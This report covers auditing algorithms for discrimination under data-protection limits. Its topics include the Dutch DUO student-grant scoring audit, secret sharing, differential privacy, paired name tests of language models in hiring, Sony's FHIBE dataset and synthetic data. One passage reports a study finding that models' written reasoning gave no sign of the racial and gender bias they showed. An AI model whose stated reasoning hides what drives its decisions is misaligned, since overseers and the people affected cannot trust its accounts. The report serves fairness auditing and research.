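In the Netherlands, the national statistics office acted as the third party in an audit of DUO, the agency that pays student grants. Students who live away from their parents can get a larger grant, and from 2012 to 2023 DUO used a simple scoring rule to find those who had only pretended to move out. Vocational students, younger students and students who lived near their parents got higher scores. DUO staff then chose whom to investigate, and an outside firm visited students' homes and questioned neighbours. If DUO decided a student had lied, it reclaimed the money and could add a fine.

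In June 2023 journalists reported that these checks fell disproportionately on students with a migration background, and the minister stopped the scoring. DUO could not check the claim itself. It does not collect data on students' origins because of the GDPR, according to Algorithm Audit's *DUO CUB bias analysis indirect discrimination*. The consulting firm PwC compared statistics by postcode and found it plausible that DUO had too often checked people in neighbourhoods with many migrants. Based on that evidence, the government apologised in March 2024 for indirect discrimination, but it still had no hard figures on the students' backgrounds, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024).

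For the follow-up, DUO sent Statistics Netherlands the students' citizen service numbers, along with their scores, the staff's choices, and the results of home visits and appeals. The statistics office already knew where residents and their parents were born, so nobody had to ask the students. It linked the records and released only tables, with figures rounded to the nearest ten and nothing on groups smaller than ten. Algorithm Audit, a non-profit foundation, received totals for 1,401 groups of students.

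Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) follows the 248,650 students who received the grant in February 2014. About 22% had a non-European migration background, meaning they or at least one parent was born outside Europe. The table compares this group with students of Dutch origin.

| What happened | How much more often |
|---|---|
| The rule labelled the student high risk | 2.0 times |
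| Staff selected the student for a home visit | 6.2 times |
| The same, among students labelled high risk | 5.5 times |
| The same, among students labelled low risk | 1.8 times |
| A home visit found no misuse | 3.0 times |

An audit of the scoring rule alone would have found the factor of two but missed the larger disparity that arose when staff chose from the list. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual employees were prejudiced. Work instructions could also have caused this disparity, for example by exempting student houses from visits.

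The tables could not show whether students with a migration background misused the grant more often. DUO had looked for misuse mainly among students its own process selected, and its two random samples were too small to settle the question. The audit also counted the grandchildren of migrants as Dutch, so if DUO checked them more often too, the true disparity was larger.

Totals were enough here partly because the rule used only three characteristics, and Statistics Netherlands could supply a total for every combination. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* later used these totals to check a method that sorts students into clusters without knowing their origins. In the cluster that the rule treated most harshly, it labelled half the students high risk, and an estimated 41% had a non-European background. In the cluster it treated most leniently, the figures were 3% and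 10%. The researchers could estimate the background shares because students with the same three characteristics always fall into the same cluster. For a model with hundreds of inputs, most combinations would describe fewer than ten people, and Statistics Netherlands would publish nothing about them.

In October 2024 a Dutch court ruled that DUO had obtained its evidence against one student unlawfully, because the selection was discriminatory. The next month the education minister announced that DUO would reverse every fine and repayment demand resulting from the scoring process since 2012, affecting about 10,000 people. In Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2024), the minister puts the cost at €47 million plus €14 million for administration, and accepts that some students who cheated will get their money back. The Dutch data protection authority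 also found the scoring discriminatory and therefore unlawful, according to Computable.

In April 2026 the state accepted liability for the harm as well. It is offering €500 to people who had a home visit but no penalty. People it penalised can take €2,000 plus interest or ask for an individual assessment instead. Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026) estimates that the scheme will cost another €80 million, about half of it for administration, and last until 2030.

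The government had already apologised for the discrimination before the audit showed how large the disparity was and at which stage it arose. Statistics Netherlands delivered the tables about two months after the apology, whereas the scoring had run for eleven years. DUO and the ministry had not acted on earlier warnings. Data protection law kept DUO from seeing students' origins, but it would have allowed the agency to ask for this audit in 2013.

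### Why few third parties exist

The British government has looked into creating similar bodies. In June 2023 CDEI, its advisory centre on data ethics, published *Enabling responsible access to demographic data to make AI systems fairer*, which drew on an opinion survey, a technical study and four expert workshops. The report examined "demographic data intermediaries", which would pass information from people willing to share it to organisations that need it for bias audits.

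The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) found that the British market for data intermediaries was only beginning to develop, and that no intermediary offered this service. Its report *Improving responsible access to demographic data to address bias* (2023) suggests that this is because demand is unclear, the data are risky to handle, and the first provider has to solve both problems. It concluded that, for now, many organisations would do best to ask people directly for their demographic data, which British law allows.

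The government then ran a Fairness Innovation Challenge to fund practical work on bias. The four winning projects, announced in 2024, dealt with recruitment, finance, health care and higher education, and none set out to build an intermediary. The EU's Data Governance Act of 2022 created rules for data intermediaries in general, including one that bars them from using the data for their own purposes. But the Act provides no legal ground for processing personal data, so an intermediary that holds people's ethnicity still needs an exception to Article 9.

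Demand is probably the hardest problem, because an intermediary is useless until it is very large. Suppose 5% of the population has registered. If a recruiter has 5,000 applicants and 150 of them (3%) are from a minority, the intermediary would know the ethnicity of seven or eight of those 150. Detecting a gap of 5 percentage points can take more than 1,300 minority applicants. Companies therefore have no reason to pay until most people have registered, and people have little reason to register until companies use the service.

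Funding and liability make this worse. A company that pays for an audit may produce evidence that can be used against it, and neither the AI Act's exception nor British equality law generally obliges a private company to commission one. A small charity that held data on the ethnicity and religion of millions of people could not afford the claims after a serious leak. It would also have to win the trust of people who had never heard of it.

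A statistics office with population registers has already solved most of these problems, because it has the data, public funding, experienced staff and a legal duty of confidentiality. But Statistics Netherlands holds data on countries of birth, not self-described ethnicity. It also routinely publishes the data it produces for clients, as Ministerie van OCW's *Nto Brief Vervolgonderzoek CBS en Algorithm Audit naar controle uitwonendenbeurs* (2024) explains. This benefits the public but will deter companies that want to see the results privately first. Governments could start by requiring public agencies to use such a service, since agencies have less excuse than companies for keeping the results secret.

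### Adding up answers that nobody can read

With secret sharing, no single organisation needs to hold the attributes. Each person splits their answer into two random-looking numbers and sends one to each of two servers.

Suppose four applicants want to reveal how many of them belong to group B, but not which ones. Each applicant writes 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no", then picks a random number from 0 to 99 and sends that number to server 1. They subtract the random number from their answer, add 100 if the result is negative, and send the result to server 2.

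| Applicant | Answer | To server 1 | To server 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 37 | 64 |
| Ben | 0 | 82 | 18 |
| Chloe | 1 | 5 | 96 |
| Dev | 0 | 61 | 39 |
| Total, dropping hundreds | | 85 | 17 |

The servers publish only their totals. Since 85 + 17 = 102, dropping the hundred gives 2, the number of applicants in group B.

The 64 that Server 2 receives from Ana doesn't reveal her answer. She could have answered 1 and picked 37, or answered 0 and picked 36, and both are equally likely. Server 1 receives only a random number.

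The servers get selection rates by repeating the sum for the people the company approved. If these were Ana, Ben and Dev, server 1 gets 80 and server 2 gets 21. These add up to 101, or 1 after dropping the hundred, so the company approved one of the two applicants in B and both of those in A. The arithmetic is exact, so an encrypted count is as accurate as an unencrypted one.

The method fails if the two servers combine their numbers, so the servers should belong to organisations with different interests. An applicant could also spoil the total by answering 50, and preventing this requires extra cryptographic checks.

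In Boston, a public-private council has used a similar method since 2015 to compare men's and women's pay across employers without seeing any employer's payroll. More than 100 employers were taking part by 2017, so encrypted counting is practical even for organisations with no special expertise.

### From counting to certifying a model

*Blind Justice* (Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues, 2018) applies secret sharing to whole models. Michael Veale, a co-author, had also co-written the 2017 proposal for a trusted third party. The paper points out two weaknesses in that proposal: people must reveal their attributes to the third party, which hackers could attack, and the company may have to reveal its model.

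In their design, the company and a regulator act as the two servers, and each holds one share of every person's sensitive attribute. Together they can do three things:

- **Certify a model.** The regulator also receives people's ordinary data, and the company enters its model in encrypted form. The computation tells both sides only whether the model meets a chosen limit on the gap between groups. If it does, the regulator keeps a digital fingerprint of the model.
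- **Train a model.** The company receives the ordinary data and trains a model that respects the limit, without seeing anyone's attribute.
- **Verify a decision.** A rejected customer can ask the regulator to check that the certified model would have made the same decision. This catches a company that swaps in another model, but only if someone affected complains.

On five real datasets of 512 to 65,536 people, certification took less than a second on a laptop. Training took between one minute and almost two hours, which is far slower than ordinary training but still practical. The standard training method is too slow and error-prone under encryption, so the researchers used a different one, whose accuracy stayed within 4 percentage points of the standard method's.

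Kilbertus and colleagues got their worst results on criminal justice data with seven sensitive attributes, one of which had only ten positive cases in the training set. As they tightened the fairness limit, the model tended to give everybody a negative prediction. They also tested only simple models and assumed that the company and the regulator follow the protocol and don't collude.

Later research uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove a statement about its model without revealing the model. OATH, a system that Franzese and colleagues published in 2024, can use them to prove that a model keeps differences between groups within a set limit. Such a proof still requires data with group labels, and its value depends on the quality of those data. For example, a company could base the proof on a sample chosen because the model treats it fairly.

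### How companies measure disparities

Several large American companies have built systems that use some of these ideas. Airbnb introduced one in 2020 that sends guests' first names and profile photos to an outside contractor, which records what race a viewer would probably perceive. Airbnb then studies these labels alongside simplified booking records, in which no combination of details is unique to one guest. In 2021, guests perceived as white succeeded in 94.1% of attempts to book, and guests perceived as Black in 91.4%. Airbnb's own simulations suggested that simplifying the records reduces statistical power only slightly.

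Perceived race is the right thing to measure if hosts react to photos. However, the contractor has to see the guests' faces, so this system depends more on trust in the contractor than on encryption.

In 2022 Meta began asking some American Instagram users about their race through the polling company YouGov. The answers are split into shares held by several outside institutions, and Meta receives only totals. This is similar to the two-server example. The results leave out people who ignore the survey.

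In 2024, LinkedIn's researchers described another design, which combines members' survey answers with estimates based on names and locations, does the calculations under encryption and adds random noise to the results. Its errors come mainly from the survey, the estimates and the noise, since encryption doesn't have to change the counts. In all three systems, the company decides what to measure and what to publish.

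### Why noise hurts small groups most

Encryption hides individual answers, but published totals can still reveal them. If a firm publishes its number of Muslim employees before and after one person leaves, anyone who knows who left can subtract to find out whether that person is Muslim. Rounding the totals, as in the Dutch tables, makes this harder but doesn't guarantee a limit on what someone can infer by combining many tables.

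Differential privacy provides such a guarantee by adding random noise. A method M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one person, and any set of results S,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

A small ε means strong privacy. If ε is 0.1, including your data can make any result at most about 11% more likely. For a simple count, the usual method adds noise with a standard deviation of √2 ÷ ε, which is about 1.4 people when ε is 1 and 14 people when ε is 0.1.

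The noise is the same size for every group, so it matters more when the group is small. The table shows typical errors, in percentage points, for a selection rate of 40% if the group's size is already known. The last column shows the error from chance alone.

| People in group | Noise, ε = 1 | Noise, ε = 0.1 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.07 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| 200 | 0.7 | 7 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 7 | 71 | 11 |

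Making a group ten times smaller multiplies the error from noise by ten, but the sampling error by only about three. In the loan example, the lender approves 80 of 200 people in group B, and its ratio of 0.67 fails the four-fifths test. With ε at 0.1, the noise alone gives the lender about a one in ten chance of passing.

Each additional query reduces privacy further. For the students of 2014, Algorithm Audit requested 14 tables, each covering every student. Keeping the total ε at 1 would leave each table an ε of 1/14, which would add noise of about 20 students to each count. That noise would hardly matter when comparing 248,650 students by origin, but it would make the counts for the smallest groups useless.

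An organisation can also have people's phones add the noise before anything leaves the device, so people don't have to trust anyone with their true answers. Partnership on AI's *Eyes Off My Data* explores this kind of approach, using Apple's digital identity cards as an example. Adding noise on each phone can make counts much less accurate. With 1,000 people and ε at 1, the simplest version is typically off by about 30 people, compared with 1.4 if someone adds the noise once at the end. Secret sharing can offer a compromise, because the servers can add the noise to a total they can't see.

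For an audit, an ε of around 1 seems reasonable for a few important comparisons. A stricter setting mostly hides disparities that affect small minorities, who are often the people the audit is meant to help.

### For whom the data are personal

European data protection law applies only to personal data, so the parties to such an audit need to know whether coded records count. *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on *EDPS v SRB*, explains why the same records can be personal data for one party but not for another.

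The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It passed some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte with codes in place of names. Several of the shareholders and creditors complained that the agency had not told them about this. The Court held that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone, because a recipient may have no realistic way to identify the people concerned. But the agency's duty to inform people depended on whether the agency itself could identify them when it collected the comments, and it could.

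The case concerned the data protection rules for EU institutions, but these define personal data in the same way as the GDPR (Baker Botts, *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*). The judgment affects each party to the recruiter's audit differently.

The recruiter can match codes to names, so its list of codes and decisions remains personal data. The recruiter must tell applicants that it will give the list to the third party, even if the third party could never identify them.

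The third party's legal position depends on what other data it holds. A list of codes and ethnicities might not be personal data in its hands. If it also has email addresses or detailed career histories, the data probably are personal, and it needs an exception to Article 9. Consent is a more plausible exception for the third party than for an employer, because the third party has no power over the applicant. Statistics Netherlands clearly handled personal data, since citizen service numbers identify people, but Dutch law authorises it to use such data for statistics.

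It is less clear whether the recruiter is responsible for ethnic data it never sees. In two 2018 judgments, the Court held that an organisation can be jointly responsible for processing without having access to the data. A recruiter that commissions the audit and decides which groups to compare may therefore need its own exception to Article 9. It could try to rely on Article 4a of the AI Act, but that article bars other parties from access to the data. The Dutch arrangement largely avoided this conflict because the statistics office already held the sensitive data and did not pass it on.

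The Court has not decided whether a server holding only one share of secret-shared data holds personal data. Each server's numbers are meaningless alone, but combining the two sets reveals everyone's ethnicity. A binding ban on combining them would support the argument that neither server holds personal data. A regulator could reply that the servers jointly process ethnic data, since that is the system's purpose. Until a court decides, a careful operator should assume that Article 9 applies.

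Totals are normally anonymous to anyone who reads them if the groups are large enough. The Council's proposed reform of the GDPR would write the idea behind *EDPS v SRB* into the regulation but exclude contractors, so it would do little for a third party that a recruiter hires and instructs.

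## Audits that use volunteers, invented people or synthetic data

An auditor who can't find out which groups a company's applicants belong to can test the company's model on cases where the group is known, such as invented applicants, paid volunteers or synthetic records that imitate a real population. The company then doesn't have to record any applicant's ethnicity, but the results may not hold for its actual applicants.

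### Changing only the name

In a paired test, the auditor gives a model two applications that are identical except for a detail that signals the applicant's group, usually the name. Economists have long sent such pairs to employers. In a 2004 American experiment, CVs with typically white names got 50% more replies than the same CVs with typically Black names.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran this experiment on 14 language models. For each of about 6,000 real American job adverts, they invented four pairs of candidates with the same education, work history, age and sex. One candidate in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The model had to say yes or no to a phone interview. Only pairs with different answers affect the result:

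gap = (pairs where only the white candidate got a yes − pairs where only the Black candidate did) ÷ all pairs

GPT-3.5, the oldest model, favoured white names by 2.1 percentage points, or (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024. Of the 13 models released since 2024, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant preference. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, while ten of the twelve newer models tested for gender preference favoured women, by 0.2 to 5.8 points.

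Such a gap is more serious when the model selects a smaller share of candidates. With a gap of 2.1 percentage points, the impact ratio is 0.96 if the model selects half of the white candidates, but 0.65 if it selects only 6% of them, which fails the four-fifths test.

Paired tests are very precise, because the two candidates in each pair differ only in the trait being tested and auditors can invent more pairs with little effort. The margin of error for GPT-3.5 was 0.3 points. A recruiter that relies on real applicants can take years to find enough members of a small group to detect a 5-point gap.

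Gao and colleagues describe a reversal since 2023, but they tested only one model from that year, and studies of models of about the same age have produced conflicting results. *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) found that a GPT model scored CVs from women higher, and CVs from Black men lower, than those from white men. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) found that an early 2024 version of GPT-3.5 gave moderately higher ratings to women and to minority applicants.

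Results also depend on how realistic the test is. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that models including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, when told not to discriminate, showed little bias in a simple hiring test. When the researchers added details such as a description of the company's culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, consistently in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning showed no sign of this bias. A vendor's model could therefore pass a simple paired test and still treat candidates differently by race or sex in use.

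The direction of the bias can also change with the task. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs, covering two sexes and six ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate a salary. On average, the estimates were 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male versions. This is consistent with the interview results, since a model can favour women for interviews and still estimate lower salaries for them. An auditor therefore has to test the same output that the employer uses. The five models included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, both more than two years old by then, so newer models may behave differently.

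The male and female versions also differed in wording, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. On 300 of the CVs, the researchers varied this wording separately from the name, title and pronouns. The male wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and recruiter role tested, while the male name, title and pronouns clearly raised it in only four. If real men and women describe themselves differently, a test that changes only names will miss that part of the gap.

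Names are also imperfect signals of a group. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that different signals of the same group have different effects on a model's average results. When Keita and colleagues checked whether models recognised the groups, the models identified the Black versions almost every time but the Native American versions only 48% of the time. An audit that finds no bias against a group is weak evidence if the model didn't recognise the group.

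### What a paired test misses

A paired test provides good evidence of disparate treatment, but it can't measure disparate impact among a system's actual applicants because it removes every difference between the groups except the protected trait.

The hiring model that relied heavily on an unbroken work history selected 40% of group A but 25% of group B. A paired test that changed only the name on a CV would find no gap, because the model did not use names. Such a test would also find no gap in a credit model that never receives names.

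Gaebler and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the same applications for teaching jobs, which they obtained from a Texas school district. They had GPT-3.5 rate 801 applicants from 1 to 5. With a cutoff of 4, white applicants passed more often than Black and Hispanic applicants, though the figures were imprecise. But when they changed only the names and similar details, GPT-3.5 gave the minority versions higher ratings. These results can both be true because real applications also differ in experience and interview answers. Removing names and pronouns from the real applications barely changed the ratios between groups.

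To compare the real applicants, the researchers had to watch interview videos and record each person's race and sex themselves. A European recruiter would need an exception to Article 9 of the GDPR to do the same.

Comparing real selection rates can also miss different treatment. Yu, Park and Moon (2026) built 60,884 synthetic CVs for *PopResume* and estimated how sex and race affected models' scores, both directly and indirectly through qualifications, names and addresses. In 6 of 120 tests, the direct and indirect effects roughly cancelled out, so an auditor who looked only at overall scores would have missed them.

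Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face claims that its screening software discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. In a case like this, a paired test could help show that screening software reacts to names, but only records of real applicants can show how many people from each group it rejected.

### Names in ChatGPT

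Most chatbot users aren't applying for anything, so OpenAI adapted the paired test to compare answers. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) replayed the first messages of real ChatGPT conversations as if the users had different names. A second model judged whether the difference between two answers reinforced a harmful stereotype, for example by advising Mary to be a nurse and John to be a doctor. Answers also vary by chance, so the researchers subtracted the cases that went against the stereotype from those that reinforced it.

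The study detected harmful gender stereotypes in fewer than 0.1% of pairs overall. The rate was highest for open-ended tasks and exceeded 2% when users asked GPT-3.5 for a story. The study found no significant differences between groups in answer quality, such as accuracy. Its results on race are less certain, because the judging model's ratings correlated well with human ratings on gender (0.86) but poorly on stereotypes of Hispanic people (0.34).

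Eloundou and colleagues point out that people in different groups write differently and ask about different things. Their method pairs every name with the same message, so it can't detect whether a group gets worse answers because of how its members write. To measure that, OpenAI would have to know which group each user belongs to.

### Paid volunteers

Some tests require real people. To check whether a face detector fails more often on dark skin, for example, auditors can use photographs of volunteers but not invented names.

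The best example is Sony's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which appeared in *Nature* in November 2025. It contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 adults from more than 80 countries and areas, who reported their own age, ancestry and pronouns. Hutiri and Hoag (2025), in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, describe the terms:

- Participants signed a consent form and received at least the minimum wage of the country where they lived.
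- Sony warned them that strangers might misuse their pictures, for example to make deepfakes.
- They can withdraw at any time and keep the money. Sony then removes their pictures and tells everyone who downloaded the dataset to delete the old version.
- Withdrawing doesn't affect software that other people have already developed with the data.

Such consent is more likely to be valid under the GDPR than a job applicant's, because people who refuse lose only a small fee.

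The pictures cost about $308,500 to collect, and quality checks, legal services and a data platform cost another $450,000. The total is about $380 per person, not counting the work of 25 researchers, engineers and managers.

Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* (2025) reports that tests with the FHIBE dataset found models that misgendered people because of their hairstyles, associated African ancestry with rural settings, or produced toxic language in response to some prompts about gender.

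FHIBE is large enough to compare broad groups but not narrow ones. Sony aimed for an even spread across 50 combinations of age, ancestry and pronouns, which would put about 40 people in each. If a face detector works for about 90% of people, the sample-size formula shows that an audit could reliably detect a gap of about 4 percentage points or more between two halves of the dataset, but only a gap of about 19 points or more between two of the 50 combinations. Having several pictures of each person makes slightly smaller gaps detectable.

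### The suits over IBM's face dataset

In 2019, IBM released Diversity in Faces, a dataset of about a million photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr, with measurements of the faces in them. IBM wanted to help researchers reduce bias in face recognition, but it had not asked the people in the pictures for permission.

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get written consent before collecting scans of people's faces. It has no exception for research on bias. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation, or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. If 1,000 people each won the lower amount, the damages would total $1 million, more than the direct cost of FHIBE.

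In 2020, Illinois residents sued IBM and four companies that had allegedly obtained the dataset: Amazon, FaceFirst, Google and Microsoft. IBM argued that the Act excludes photographs, but the judge rejected this argument and let most of the claims proceed, according to Biometric Update's *Six of eight claims in IBM biometric data privacy suit upheld*. Inside Privacy's *What the Diversity in Faces Litigation Means for Biometric Technologies* reports that the cases against IBM and FaceFirst ended by agreement. Amazon and Microsoft won because their conduct had too little connection with Illinois. A court dismissed the Google case in March 2024 but revived part of it that December, and Google then settled on undisclosed terms, according to CADE's *Google settles biometric privacy lawsuit over facial recognition dataset*.

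These outcomes leave it unclear whether a company may scan scraped faces to look for bias. Amazon and Microsoft also defeated a claim that they had profited unfairly from the dataset, partly by showing that they hadn't used it to improve their face recognition. A company that used such a dataset to improve its face recognition couldn't make that argument.

The lack of lawful data has also discouraged testing. According to Sony AI, some developers decided not to check for bias because they had no responsible way to do it.

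### Who volunteers and who doesn't

Sony did not accept residents of California, Illinois, Texas or Washington, where more than a quarter of Americans live. The datasheet gives no reason, but all four states have laws that protect biometric data. Sony also excluded residents of mainland China and of countries under US sanctions, and anyone who failed a short English test. It left out children because of complicated privacy problems, although the project's leader says in AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025) that including them would have made the dataset more useful.

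Among those who could take part, younger people and people of African or Asian ancestry were overrepresented, and older people were underrepresented. Researchers can still compare groups of uneven size, and weighting can correct for the imbalance in an overall average, but it can't make up for people who are missing altogether.

The volunteers may also be unrepresentative of their own groups. An older person who signs up for online work probably takes clearer photographs than most people of that age. If so, audits that use FHIBE will underestimate how often a model fails for older people in general. People with good reason to fear exposure, such as refugees, are unlikely to put their faces in a public dataset for a small fee.

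Protecting the volunteers also limits what an auditor can learn. Sony publishes disability information only as totals, so nobody outside the company can check from the labels whether a model works worse for disabled people. FHIBE's terms of use prohibit testing some high-risk systems in areas such as work and education, so a recruiter probably can't use it to check a tool that analyses video interviews.

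Volunteers are most useful when the right answer is visible in the data, such as where a face is in a picture. They are much less useful for lending, because a volunteer who never received the loan can't show whether the lender was wrong to refuse it.

### How synthetic data are made

Synthetic data are invented records with similar statistics to real ones. A generator learns how often characteristics occur together in a real dataset, then draws new records in the same proportions. If 15% of real applicants belong to group B and live in the south of the city, about 15% of the synthetic ones will too. An auditor can then run the company's model on the synthetic applicants and compare the results for each group.

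A synthetic data generator needs information about how group membership relates to the model's other inputs. Suppose 800 people from group A and 200 from group B apply for a job, and the model selects everyone with an unbroken work history, which 70% of group A and 35% of group B have. The true impact ratio, group B's selection rate divided by group A's, is 0.5. If the generator is given only the size of each group and the share of all applicants with an unbroken history, 63%, it will apply that rate to both groups, and the audit will find a ratio of 1. Correcting this requires collecting real data on group membership and work history together, which the synthetic data were supposed to make unnecessary.

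PopResume avoids this problem by using data that American survey agencies have already collected. Yu and colleagues took race, sex, age, education and state of residence from a large census survey, estimated work experience from a second survey, and added names from official lists. They suggest that the EU Labour Force Survey could support a similar dataset in Europe. However, that survey records country of birth but not ethnicity, so European auditors, who find it hardest to get real ethnic data, would also have the least data for building synthetic datasets.

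Synthetic CVs also describe a population rather than a particular employer's applicants. PopResume is modelled on people who already work in five occupations, and its fixed templates leave out unusual careers and differences in writing style. The salary study by Keita and colleagues suggests that wording alone can change a model's answer.

Making synthetic data from real records of ethnicity is itself processing under Article 9, so whoever does it needs an exception. But it only has to be done once, for example by a statistics office that lawfully holds such records. Many auditors could then use the synthetic dataset without seeing the originals.

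### Whether synthetic data reveal known gaps

Researchers can test a generator by hiding the group labels in a real dataset, making synthetic data, and comparing the disparities in the two. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) reports such tests on several datasets common in fairness research. The tests simulated cases where the protected attributes are in one dataset and the model's other inputs are in another. In some tests, the two datasets shared only one variable. The fairness measures from the synthetic data closely matched those from the real data.

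This is encouraging but can't be true in general. If the shared variable is an applicant's district, the combined data can show disparities that come from where people live, but not how work history differs between groups within a district, because neither dataset contains that information. An auditor who has only the two separate datasets can't tell how much of the disparity the combined data leave out.

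*Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2025) tested a different method, which starts from complete real data and adds random noise to protect individuals. For every dataset, the fairness measures differed from the real ones by less than 0.1 on average, which the paper describes as a good approximation. But an error of 0.1 could turn an impact ratio of 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule, into 0.85, which passes, and some errors will be larger than the average. Auditors can therefore use data of this quality to detect large disparities, but not to determine whether a system near the threshold passes.

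### When the law still allows sensitive data

Under Article 4a of the AI Act, a company may use special category data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. Whether they would be depends on what the company wants to find out:

| Question | Would other data be enough? |
|---|---|
| Does the model react to an applicant's name? | Usually, with a paired test |
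| Does a face detector work worse for some groups of adults? | Sometimes, with volunteers' pictures |
| Do selection rates differ among this year's applicants? | Perhaps, with anonymous headcounts, but not with invented people |
| Does the model reject more suitable applicants from one group? | Rarely, because this requires real outcomes linked to each person's group |

A company may not need sensitive data to correct a model's reaction to names. Karvonen and Marks used invented examples to find the patterns inside models that distinguish Black from white people and women from men. They then shifted those patterns to a neutral midpoint whenever the models assessed a candidate. This reduced the gaps between groups to below 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually below 1, with little loss of general ability in most models. It also worked when the only clue to a candidate's race was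 the college they attended. But a model corrected this way could still reject more people from one group because of their work histories.

The company should therefore write down exactly which bias it is looking for. If it says only that it wants to "check for bias", a regulator can reply that a paired test would be enough. But a paired test would not work for comparing true positive rates between ethnic groups among the company's own applicants. If that is the company's aim, a paired test that finds no bias is no reason to refuse permission for the larger audit.

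Synthetic data are harder to judge, because a company can't know whether they reproduce its own disparities until it compares them with real data. A sensible rule would let the company first collect labels for a small sample, perhaps the 336 people per group needed to detect a gap of 10 points. If audits of the synthetic data and the sample produced much the same result, the company could use the synthetic data for later audits, until its model or its applicants changed enough to require a new sample.
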